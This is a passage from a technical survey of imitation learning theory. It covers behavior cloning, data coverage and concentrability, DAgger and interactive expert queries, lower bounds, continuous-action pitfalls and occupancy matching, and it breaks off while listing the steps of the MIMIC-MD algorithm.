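# Interactive access and data coverage in imitation learning: lower bounds and the protocols that escape them

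## Imitation learning, Markov games and what data coverage means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns to act by studying what an expert did in each situation. Unlike a reinforcement learning program, it does not see rewards, which are numerical scores for how well it is doing. The approach suits tasks where showing the right behavior is easier than writing a formula for it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example, and lists applications including autonomous driving in the late 1980s, helicopter flight and game-playing programs.

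Recordings of an expert contain only the situations the expert encountered. A learner that acts a little differently can end up in situations missing from the recordings, and in a game an opponent can lead it there on purpose. How much worse the learner then performs depends partly on data coverage, meaning how well the recordings represent the situations that will arise. It also depends on interactive access, meaning whether the learner can ask the expert what to do in a new situation. The theory of both uses two mathematical models, the Markov decision process, which has a single decision maker, and the Markov game, which has several.

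### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and a horizon H, which is the number of steps. At each step h, the learner is in a state s and takes an action a. It earns a reward r_h(s, a), here between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. One run through the H steps is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

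A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π_h(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s at step h. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over an episode,

V(π) = E[r_1(s_1, a_1) + r_2(s_2, a_2) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H)],

which lies between 0 and H. In imitation learning the rewards exist and the learner's policy will have to earn them, but the learner has to prepare for them unseen. The usual yardstick is the expert's own value. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy at all and need not be the best one.

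Most of what follows depends on how often each state comes up. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define the occupancy d_h(s; π) as the probability of being in state s at step h when the learner follows π. Suppose a robot starts at a junction and its policy turns left nine times in ten. At step 2, the left-hand corridor has occupancy 0.9 and the right-hand one 0.1. The policy can affect occupancy only from step 2 on, because the occupancy at step 1 is the distribution of starting states.

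The value of a policy π can also be written using occupancy, as the sum of d_h(s; π) π_h(a | s) r_h(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. A bad action in a state with zero occupancy therefore does not lower the value, and two policies that differ only in states neither of them reaches have the same value.

Some papers use an infinite horizon instead of a fixed one and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some discount factor γ below 1. Occupancy is then a discounted average over all time steps, (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s), where the factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, so γ = 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 100. Results for one version apply to the other with little change.

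### Behavior cloning and total variation distance

Behavior cloning (BC) is the simplest way to imitate, and Foster and colleagues call it the dominant method for learning from recordings. It is supervised learning with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct answer. The usual version is maximum likelihood, in which the learner picks, from the policies it can represent, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect the choice. Behavior cloning therefore needs no knowledge of how the environment works.

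With a finite number of states and no restriction on the policy (the "tabular" case), the answer comes from counting. If N(s) is the number of times state s appears in the data and N(s, a) the number of times the expert took action a there, the cloned policy is

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s).

If the expert braked on 30 of 40 recorded visits to a state, the clone brakes there with probability 0.75. The formula is undefined for a state with no recorded visits, so by convention the clone chooses uniformly at random among the actions, as a placeholder that carries no information about the expert.

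Comparing the clone with the expert calls for a distance between two probability distributions. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a finite set of actions it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(π(· | s), π̂(· | s)) = ½ Σ_a |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)|.

If the expert brakes with probability 0.75 and the clone with probability 0.6, and both otherwise coast, the distance is 0.15. When the expert always takes the same action in a state, the distance is the probability that the clone takes a different one, so it can be called an error rate.

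This distance bounds the lost reward. If a quantity ranges between 0 and H, its averages under two distributions at distance x differ by at most xH. So if the expert and the clone differ by x at one state and play identically afterwards, the clone loses at most xH in expected reward. To assess the whole policy, we average the distance over states, and the result depends on how much weight each state gets. Supervised learning makes this average small under the distribution that produced the data, but the policy may encounter a different distribution of states in use.

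### Markov games, best responses and the Nash gap

A two-player zero-sum Markov game adds an opponent. At each step, both players see the state and choose actions at the same time, a for player 1 and b for player 2. The pair of actions determines the reward r_h(s, a, b) and the probabilities of the next state. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. The value V(μ, ν) is player 1's average total reward when player 1 follows policy μ and player 2 follows policy ν. Player 1 tries to maximize this value, and player 2 tries to minimize it.

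A best response to ν is a policy that earns player 1 the most against ν. There may be several, all with the same value. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing policy alone. The Nash gap, or exploitability, measures how far a pair is from that condition:

Nash gap(μ, ν) = max_μ′ V(μ′, ν) − min_ν′ V(μ, ν′).

Adding and subtracting V(μ, ν) splits the gap into two parts, the amounts each player would gain by switching to a best response. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes the gap this way for one-step games. Neither part can be negative, and both are zero exactly at an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues use the larger gain instead of the sum. From a given starting state, the sum is at most twice the larger gain, so the choice has no effect on how fast a method learns.

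Matching Pennies shows why the gap is a stricter test than the value. Each player shows heads or tails; player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. In equilibrium both players randomize evenly, and the value, which is player 1's average score, is 0. If player 1 shows heads 70% of the time while player 2 keeps randomizing evenly, the value is still 0. But player 2 could switch to tails every time, and player 1 would then lose an average of 0.4 per round (0.7 − 0.3), so the Nash gap is 0.4. A copy of an equilibrium policy can therefore match the expert's score against the expert's usual opponent and still be easy to beat.

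In the imitation version of the problem, the expert is a pair of policies (μE, νE) that form a Nash equilibrium, and the learner has to produce a pair (μ̂, ν̂) with a small gap. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, were the first to work out how many expert samples this takes. They focused on two-player zero-sum games for simplicity. These games also have equilibria that one can compute efficiently when the game is fully known. Chen and colleagues note that the same computation is PPAD-hard for more general rewards, which is strong evidence that no efficient method exists.

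Markov games stay close to single-agent theory for one reason. If player 2 commits to a policy ν, the game becomes an ordinary MDP for player 1. The opponent's random choices blend into the environment, and player 1 faces the transition probabilities

P_h^ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν_h(b | s) P_h(s′ | s, a, b),

with the rewards averaged over b in the same way. Suppose player 1 can advance to a goal unless player 2 blocks, and ν blocks 30% of the time. As far as player 1 is concerned, advancing is an action that succeeds with probability 0.7, and it makes no difference whether the other 30% comes from an opponent or from a slippery floor. Finding a best response therefore means finding the best policy in an MDP, and in an MDP some best policy always takes a definite action in each state. An exploiter has no need to randomize.

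But the MDP depends on which policy is fixed, so an opponent facing the clone μ̂ solves a different problem from one facing the expert μE. If the clone is weak in some state, going there may be the best plan against the clone but a poor one against the expert.

### Four kinds of access

How a learner can address its weak states depends on what it is allowed to observe and whom it is allowed to query. Researchers have studied four arrangements, all of which hide rewards from the learner.

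| Access | Whose actions produce the states | Where the learner knows the expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations only | The expert's | At recorded states |
| Demonstrations plus known transitions | The expert's; the learner can calculate where other actions would lead | At recorded states |
| Demonstrations plus rollouts | The expert's in the recordings, the learner's in new episodes | At recorded states |
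| Expert queries | The learner's | At any state it reaches and asks about |

A learner with only recorded demonstrations receives a fixed set of trajectories. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) allows a slightly more general form, in which states come from a data distribution ρ_h and actions come from the equilibrium policies at those states. Usually ρ_h is the occupancy of the equilibrium pair.

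A learner that knows the transitions can compute the occupancy of any policy and determine which states an opponent could force, all without interacting with the environment. A learner with rollout access can instead run policies and estimate the transition probabilities from what it observes. In both cases, the learner may discover a dangerous state without knowing what the expert would do there.

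Rollouts are therefore less useful here than in reinforcement learning. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard protocol for that field, in which the learner runs a policy and observes the states, actions and rewards. In a new state it can try several actions and compare their rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent with online access can create its own coverage, whereas the coverage of offline data is fixed. An imitation learner with rollouts can create coverage of states, but it has no rewards to judge its actions by, and it sees the expert's actions only in the recordings.

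Expert queries give the learner expert actions at the states it visits. In the version that Foster and colleagues analyze, the learner picks a policy for each episode and runs it, and the expert gives an action at every state along the way. The learner executes its own action and adds the expert's to the training data. In the game version, the learner starts with no demonstrations. It chooses policies for both players, collects a trajectory, and may ask for either player's equilibrium action at the states it visits. Because the expert must stay available throughout training, theoretical analyses count queries as carefully as demonstrations.

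In imitation learning, "interactive" means that the learner can interact with the expert, so a learner with recordings of the expert and unlimited rollouts is still non-interactive, or offline. Foster and colleagues use "online imitation learning" for the setting with expert queries, while "online" in reinforcement learning usually means only that the learner can act in the environment.

### Concentrability and the change of measure

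Coverage needs a number. Let ρ(s) be the probability of state s in the data and d(s) its probability under some target distribution, the one that will matter when the policy is in use. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C = max_s d(s) / ρ(s),

with 0/0 counted as 0. When the distributions change from step to step, one takes the largest ratio over steps as well. Chen and colleagues give a short argument that C is never below 1. The largest ratio is at least as big as the ratio of the two sums, Σ d(s) / Σ ρ(s), and both sums equal 1. The coefficient is exactly 1 when the data follow the target distribution. It is infinite when the target distribution includes a state that the data never contain.

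Reinforcement learning usually takes the ratio over state-action pairs, because the learner has to find out how much reward each important action brings. In imitation learning, the ratio over states is enough, because the learner's task is to copy the expert's choices in each state.

The coefficient also depends on which policies it is computed over. Chen and colleagues mainly use a single-policy version, which compares the data with the occupancy of one optimal policy. Xie and colleagues take the largest ratio over a class of policies. This requires much more of the data, because a recording of one good route may cover that route perfectly and leave out every alternative. If the data are spread evenly over S states, the coefficient is at most S for every policy, because no d(s) exceeds 1 and every ρ(s) equals 1/S.

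The coefficient earns its place through a step known as a change of measure. Let e(s) be the clone's error at state s, for instance its total variation distance from the expert. Then

Σ_s d(s) e(s) = Σ_s ρ(s) · [d(s)/ρ(s)] · e(s) ≤ C · Σ_s ρ(s) e(s).

The equality follows from multiplying and dividing by ρ(s), which requires ρ(s) to be positive wherever d(s) is. The inequality follows from replacing each ratio with the largest one, which is valid because the errors are distances and so are never negative. The average error under the target distribution is therefore at most C times the average error under the data distribution.

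Suppose one state makes up 1% of the data, and the cloned policy errs there 30% of the time and nowhere else. Its average error on the data is only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. If an opponent always leads play into that state, the average error rises to 0.3. The coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100, so the bound gives 100 × 0.003 = 0.3, which matches the actual error. If the opponent could force the state only half the time, the coefficient would fall to 50 and the error to 0.15.

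The bound is exact here because all the error is in the state with the worst ratio. If the clone instead erred 0.3% of the time in every state, its average error on the data would still be 0.003, but no opponent could raise it by steering play toward particular states. The bound would still be 0.3. A large coefficient means that the error could grow a lot, but the actual growth depends on where the errors fall. They tend to fall in rare states because those have few examples to learn from. Of 10,000 recorded states, about 100 would come from the 1% state, and collecting 10,000 examples of it would take about a million recorded states.

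More recordings don't help with a state that never appears in them. The clone uses the uniform placeholder there, its average error on the data stays at zero whatever it does there, and the coefficient is infinite, so the inequality gives no useful bound. This does not prove that learning is impossible, because a better method might get around the missing state. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, an argument that covers every possible method.

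The learner also cannot determine the coefficient from its own data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about the single-policy version, which is defined using an optimal policy that the learner does not know. In the example, a test on held-out recordings would show an error of 0.003 and would not reveal the 0.3.

The coverage requirement then depends on the target distribution and who chooses it. With a single agent, no adversary can steer the learner away from the data, and Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for behavior cloning with no concentrability coefficient. In a game, the opponent chooses the target distribution and can do so after studying the finished clone. The data may have to cover best responses to the equilibrium policies, which gives the coefficient C(E), or best responses to any policy the learner might output, which gives the larger C_max.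 Expert queries change the other term in the ratio, the data distribution, by letting the learner choose where its data come from.

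## Why one agent can learn from recorded demonstrations alone

For a single agent, the recordings do not have to cover the states that the clone's errors can lead it to. The reason is the performance difference lemma, an identity that splits the clone's lost reward into one contribution per step.

### The performance difference lemma

Let Q_h^π(s, a) be the average total reward from step h to the end of the episode when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Q_h^π(s, π′) is the same quantity when π′ chooses the action at step h and π chooses all later ones.

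Now suppose the expert πE plays the first h steps of an episode and the clone π̂ plays the rest, and let W_h be the value of this relay. The clone plays everything when h = 0, so W_0 = V(π̂), and the expert plays everything when h = H, so W_H = V(πE). The lost reward is therefore

V(πE) − V(π̂) = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + … + (W_H − W_{H−1}).

Neighboring relays differ in a single decision. In both W_h and W_{h−1} the expert plays the first h − 1 steps, so the state at step h follows the expert's occupancy, and in both the clone plays everything after step h. Only the action at step h differs, which gives the expert-weighted form of the lemma:

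V(πE) − V(π̂) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h(s; πE) [Q_h^π̂(s, πE) − Q_h^π̂(s, π̂)].

If the clone starts and the expert takes over, the same argument gives the learner-weighted form:

V(πE) − V(π̂) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h(s; π̂) [Q_h^πE(s, πE) − Q_h^πE(s, π̂)].

Both are exact, but they lead to different bounds.

In the expert-weighted form, Q lies between 0 and H, so each bracket is at most H times the total variation distance between the expert's and the clone's actions. Let ε be the average of that distance over the expert's states and the H steps. The lost reward is then at most H²ε. Supervised learning makes ε small because the recordings come from the expert's occupancy, the same distribution used to define ε. For the same reason, the bound has no concentrability coefficient.

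States off the expert's path matter only through Q^π̂, which measures the clone's expected reward after an error. The bound already allows for the worst case, in which the clone loses all the remaining reward. The clone can reach these states only if it first departs from the expert's choice in a state the expert visits.

The brackets in the learner-weighted form can be much smaller, because they measure how much one wrong action hurts performance when the expert corrects for it afterwards. But the weights come from the clone's occupancy, and converting from the recorded occupancy to the clone's would bring back the concentrability coefficient. A learner that can ask the expert for actions along its own path avoids this conversion, because it can measure and reduce its error in the states that the formula weights.

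### Compounding errors and DAgger

The older account of cloning stressed the factor H² in the bound on lost reward, where H is the horizon. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this factor arises because the learner's actions influence its later inputs, so errors compound. Suppose the clone receives one unit of reward per step until its first error and nothing from then on, and that it errs with probability ε at each step. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses H − t + 1 units of reward, so for small ε the expected loss is about εH²/2. With an error rate of 0.1% and 50 steps, the clone loses about 1.3 units of reward on average. Fifty unrelated predictions at the same error rate would contain only 0.05 errors on average.

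An error can have this effect without being fatal. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. Their formula for it matches a binary sequence in which each error flips all later outputs until another error flips them back. In such a sequence, a predictor that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output averages 9.4 errors over 50 outputs.

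The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert acts for some episodes, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and queries the expert at every state along the way.
3. The learner adds these labeled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
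4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for many rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In an optional variant, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2, and its share shrinks over the rounds. Early policies make many errors and would otherwise collect labels in states that a better policy never visits. However, the paper reports that the version without this mixing often performs best.

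The analysis of DAgger uses online learning, where a learner picks a policy each round and only then finds out that round's loss function. Here the loss is the policy's disagreement with the expert on the states that the policy visits. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight, and a method is no-regret if its average regret goes to zero. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret for strongly convex losses. So if some policy would have agreed with the expert on the states from all the rounds, then the policies the learner used must, on average, have agreed with the expert on their own states, which is what the learner-weighted form of the lemma requires.

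The remaining ingredient is recoverability. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately:

μ = max over h, s and a of [Q_h^πE(s, πE) − Q_h^πE(s, a)],

counting negative differences as zero. A driver who drifts toward the edge of a lane and can steer back has a small μ. Beside a cliff, μ can be as large as H. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate the DAgger guarantee compactly: the lost reward is at most μH times the sum of two terms, the average error of the best fixed policy and the average regret. If both terms together come to 0.001, with H = 50 and μ = 2, the learner loses at most 0.1, whereas H²ε would be 2.5. If μ equals H, the advantage disappears.

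### A limit that queries do not remove

Proving that imitation is hard requires a lower bound, in terms of the amount of data, that applies to every learner, and earlier work had not provided one. The quadratic upper bound for behavior cloning is not enough, because another method might do better. Ross and Bagnell had constructed a problem in which a particular policy loses on the order of H²ε, but as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, behavior cloning solves that problem perfectly after a single expert trajectory.

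They supplied one for problems with S states and N trajectories, in which the policy may use a different rule at each step. If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state at a given step reveals the right action there, so the clone can err only at states missing from the recordings at that step. A state that comes up with probability p is missing from all N trajectories with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This is small for common states because they are almost never missing, and for extremely rare ones because they seldom come up. The worst case is a state that comes up about once in N trajectories, which adds about 0.37/N. With S states, the error per step is therefore at most of order S/N, and the expert-weighted lemma then bounds the loss at order SH²/N.

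The lower bound comes from a problem in which nearly every state has that worst frequency:

- One state is common, S − 2 states each have probability 1/(N + 1), and a "bad" state has starting probability zero.
- In every state except the bad one, the expert's action earns 1 and draws the next state afresh from the starting distribution.
- Any other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state, where the agent stays without reward until the episode ends.
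- The expert's action is random and independent for each state and each step, so the learner cannot infer it from other states.

The expert earns the full reward of H. The learner has no information about the right action in a rare state missing from its data, and a wrong guess loses all reward for the rest of the episode. The chance of meeting such a state is of order S/N at each step. Summing the expected losses over all H steps gives a loss of order SH²/N for any learner, up to the maximum of H.

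Querying the expert does not help here. If the learner departs from the expert's action, it enters the bad state and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by following the expert at every step, which produces the same data as N recordings. In the worst case, therefore, no interactive or offline method improves on behavior cloning by more than a constant factor.

With S = 100, H = 50 and N = 100,000, the formula gives a loss of 100 × 2,500 / 100,000 = 2.5 out of a possible 50, ignoring constants. With constants included, a learner that follows the expert throughout loses about 0.46 in this construction when there are so many actions that a guess almost never succeeds. The scaling is more reliable than either number, and it implies that doubling the horizon quadruples the number of trajectories needed for the same loss.

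This does not contradict DAgger's better guarantee, because recovery is impossible in this problem and μ equals H. The construction also assumes the learner does not know the transitions; a learner that knows them can do better.

### Counting failed episodes instead of failed steps

In the construction, the expert's action in a state at step 3 is unrelated to its action in the same state at step 30, so the learner must learn each step separately. Learning is easier when a neural network uses the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues analyzed general sets of policies and found that the loss from cloning grows only linearly with the horizon when the weights are shared this way.

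Their main assumption is realizability, meaning that the expert's policy belongs to the set Π of policies from which the learner chooses. Let K be the natural logarithm of the number of policies in Π. When everything is deterministic, let p be the probability that a given candidate policy disagrees with the expert at least once along an expert trajectory. The candidate agrees with all n recorded trajectories with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). Summing this bound over all candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the recordings has p at most (K + ln(1/δ))/n. Cloning with log loss, which is the same as maximum likelihood, selects one of these candidates, because a deterministic policy that contradicts even one recorded action gives that action probability zero and so has infinite log loss.

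Until they first disagree, the clone and the expert take the same actions and so encounter the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. The clone loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most H in an episode with one, so its expected loss is at most H(K + ln(1/δ))/n. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories, 50 steps and 99% confidence, this bound is about 0.09.

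The older analysis would multiply that figure by another 50. It starts from the error rate per step, which does not determine how the errors are distributed across episodes. An error rate of 0.1% over 50 steps could mean one error in each of 5% of episodes, or 50 errors in each of 0.1% of episodes. The lost reward depends on how many episodes contain an error, and the trajectory-level argument bounds that number directly.

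The proof by Foster and colleagues also covers policies that randomize. It replaces the count of disagreements with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. Maximum likelihood shrinks this distance at a rate of K/n. When the expert is deterministic, the loss is again at most of order RK/n, where R is the largest total reward an episode can yield. If R stays fixed as episodes get longer, this bound depends on the horizon only through K.

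Counting policies shows that this agrees with the SH²/N bound. With S states and A actions, K is S ln A if one rule applies at all steps, and HS ln A if each step has its own rule. The second value brings back the factor H². The paper's experiments fit the same pattern. With total reward rescaled to stay constant, the clone's loss did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

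An expert that randomizes is harder to imitate. The guarantee weakens to order H√(K/n), so halving the loss takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. Interactive learners provably face the same limit in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues had earlier obtained a rate of SH² log(N)/N for randomizing experts, but for the loss averaged over possible datasets. The results are compatible because the clone of an imperfect expert sometimes beats the expert, and these gains offset losses in the average.

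For deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order H/n for every learner, interactive or not. The bound holds even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies, known transitions and μ = 1. For example, suppose each episode starts in state y with probability 1/n and in state x otherwise, and never changes state. The two candidate experts act alike in x and differently in y. In n episodes, the learner misses y about 37% of the time and then has to guess. One wrong action loses only 1 unit of reward, but the learner's policy repeats it for H steps. Being allowed to query the expert in y doesn't help, because the learner cannot steer toward y.

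Interaction still helps when each step has its own policy, because DAgger can then learn to correct errors step by step. For a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the two upper bounds compare as follows, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms:

| Set of policies | Cloning with log loss | DAgger with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One rule shared by all steps | HK/n | μHK/n |
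| A separate rule for each step | HK/n, with K growing in proportion to H | μK/n, with the same K |

DAgger improves on cloning by a factor of H/μ in the bottom row, but in the top row it improves only if μ is well below 1. The authors consider the top row more relevant because most practical systems share parameters across steps.

### Special cases where interaction helps

The lower bound applies to the worst case over sets of policies, so interaction can still help in particular problems. Foster and colleagues constructed three problems where it does.

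One example has only two steps, so DAgger's advantage in it does not depend on the long horizon that motivated the algorithm. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the rule for correcting a bad first action is simple. An offline learner restricted to policies in Π has to learn the complicated pattern, which takes a number of trajectories proportional to K. DAgger can get the first action wrong, reach the resulting state and learn the correction, so it matches the expert's value after a number of episodes that does not depend on K.

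In a similar two-step problem, the expert reports how much each available action is worth. An interactive learner can then pick good actions without reproducing a complicated expert. Adding these values to recorded trajectories does not help, and neither does interaction without them.

The last construction adds a state where the expert's action reveals which candidate policy it follows. The expert never visits this state, so it never appears in recordings. DAgger does not deliberately steer toward it either, and still loses on the order of H/n. A learner that deliberately goes there and queries the expert can identify the policy almost at once. The paper calls these examples "somewhat contrived", and it does not establish how often real tasks look like this. The examples do show that an expert's answer can be most valuable in a state the expert would never visit. Interaction can also help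 when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, a case the realizability assumption excludes.

### Paying for labels one state at a time

All these comparisons count trajectories, so H answers given to an interactive learner in one episode count the same as one demonstration given to an offline learner. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count individual answers instead, which changes how the two learners rank.

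In STAGGER, the learner runs its current policy for an episode, picks one visited state at random, asks the expert about that state only, and updates. For a deterministic expert in the learner's set of policies, the loss after N answers is at most of order μHK/N. Suppose an interactive answer costs C times as much as one recorded state-action pair. The budget for N answers then buys CN/H full demonstrations, and the bound for cloning becomes RHK/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. With 1,000 steps and a reward of up to 1 per step, R is 1,000, so if μ = 10, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as an answer costs well under 100 times as much as a recorded pair.

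In the two-state example, STAGGER saves labels because all H labels in a demonstration that starts in y repeat the same answer. Asking for one label per episode loses almost no information and lets the learner sample H times as many starting states with the same number of labels. The lower bound for interactive learners still holds because it applies to the number of episodes, and STAGGER uses many more of them. Li and Zhang treat the effort of running these extra episodes as negligible, which is reasonable in a simulator but less so on a physical robot.

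STAGGER was tested on four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps each. On several of them it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. These tasks have continuous actions, which the theory does not cover.

Their hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first uses demonstrations to discard every policy that contradicts them and then queries the expert. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two separate ones, but in some problems it does far better than either. In their example, the expert walks along a cliff edge and occasionally steps onto a safe slope:

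- A wrong action on the edge is fatal.
- A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that does not know the way out stays for the rest of the episode.
- The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations do not show how to leave it.

Cloning can only avoid the rest area by learning the right action almost everywhere on the slope. A learner that relies on queries alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much. The hybrid learner learns how to act at the cliff edge from demonstrations, and when it enters the rest area, it queries the expert on how to leave. It matches the expert with about S/H demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of queries. Cloning still loses a constant fraction of the reward after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, and STAGGER does too after a number of queries proportional to HS. In a simulation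 with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, cloning still did poorly when its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope.

This is consistent with the expert-weighted lemma. The rest area reduces the clone's reward only because the clone makes errors on the slope, which the expert does visit, and enough demonstrations would eliminate those errors. Querying the expert takes much less expert data, because one answer makes the errors harmless.

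### Continuous actions

The argument for cloning is weaker in robotics, where an action may be a steering angle or a motor force. The lemma still holds, but the bound on its bracketed terms uses the probability that the clone and the expert choose different actions, and with continuous actions that probability can be 1 even for an excellent clone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that changes no faster than its input. From n exact samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but it will almost never output exactly the right number.

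The natural fix is to measure how far the clone's actions are from the expert's. If a small shift in an action changes the later reward by at most L times the size of the shift, the lost reward is at most L times the total distance between the clone's and the expert's actions on the expert's states. But L depends on how the clone behaves after the shift. If the clone amplifies small deviations, L grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps.

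This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out exponentially fast both when the controls are set to zero and when the expert is in charge. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this by constructing a family of such problems in which a learner can achieve a small error ε_n on the expert's states. But for any learner that produces "simple" policies, some problem in the family leads to a loss of at least a constant times 1.05^H ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling. A simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that does not depend on the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

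The proof pairs two possible environments with two experts. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which pair is real. Setting the controls to zero would be safe in both environments but would not imitate either expert. A learner that does imitate risks using the wrong expert's corrections, which would make small deviations grow at every step. The result holds however the learner processes the recordings, even when the reward is known. If the environment may be unstable, no offline learner can avoid exponential growth in these deviations, whatever kind of policy it uses.

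In the stable case, the lower bound does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at once, or to policies whose randomness varies with the state, as it does in the diffusion models now common in robotics. In the paper's simulations, both kinds of policy reduced the error. Ordinary cloning also avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough around its usual path, even when the environment would be unstable without the expert's control. A single agent in this setting therefore needs data coverage near the expert's path, which the discrete theory did not require.

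Many current robot models instead divide continuous actions into a finite number of bins. Cao and Xie (2026) showed in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that cloning with log loss then regains its usual dependence on the number of trajectories. Rounding adds an error that more data cannot remove, but this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the environment is stable under the expert and the probabilities of the rounded actions change gradually from one state to the next. The second condition is hard to meet because a deterministic policy jumps from one bin to another, so binning alone does not escape the exponential lower bound.

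Every guarantee so far also assumes that the clone acts in the environment where the expert made the recordings. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies changes in the transition probabilities. If the expert would visit entirely different states in the new environment, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one do not determine the expert's actions there. The paper's method compares several policies that fit the recordings and stops the episode when their actions first differ. To choose these policies, the method needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. An opponent in a Markov game can cause the same kind of change by switching policies.

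## What environment access adds when the expert cannot be queried

A learner that knows the transition probabilities, or can estimate them from rollouts, has no expert action for a state missing from the recordings, but it can work out where each action would lead. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares this to driving a car that has left the road. The driver can recover by heading back to the main road, but only if they know how the car moves.

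Knowing the transitions is enough to solve the problem used to prove the SH²/N lower bound for N trajectories. In that problem, every wrong action leads to a bad state that the expert never enters, so the learner can rule out the wrong actions in every other state, including states that don't appear in the trajectories.

### Matching the expert's occupancy

The general method is occupancy matching, where occupancy now means the probability of each state-action pair at each step. Two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected total reward under any reward function, so the learner doesn't need to know the rewards. It can compute the occupancy of every candidate policy from the transition probabilities and choose the policy whose occupancy is closest to the frequencies in the recordings. If the occupancies of two policies are at total variation distance x_h at step h, their values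 differ by at most x_1 + … + x_H.

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where matching beats cloning. The expert's action always sends the agent to one of n states at random, and a small set of recordings misses some of them. In a missing state, the clone has to guess, but the matching learner takes the expert's action because that action can bring it back to the recorded states.

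Practical versions often search for a reward function under which the expert outscores the learner by as much as possible, while adjusting the policy to close that gap. This approach is called adversarial imitation learning, and its best-known method is GAIL (2016).

Matching has its own weakness because the recorded frequencies are noisy. In a second example from Swamy and colleagues, the expert's action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the agent then stays there for the rest of the episode. With 10,000 trajectories, the recorded share of the bad state is typically off by about 0.005. If the recordings contain too many bad outcomes, the learner can reproduce that share by sometimes taking a different action from the expert's. This makes the match worse at the first step but better at all the later ones. Over 50 steps, the learner loses about 0.25 units of reward,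 even though the recordings show the right action and a clone would copy it.

In general, the frequencies at each step have an error of order √(S/N), so the loss from matching is of order H√(S/N). This loss grows only linearly with the horizon, but it shrinks as 1/√N, which is slower than the 1/N rate for cloning a deterministic expert.

### Copying where possible, matching elsewhere

In their 2020 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues combined the two methods in an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, for known transitions and a deterministic expert:

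1. The learner splits the recordings at random into two halves.
2. In every state that appears in the first half at a given step, it commits to the expert's recorded action.
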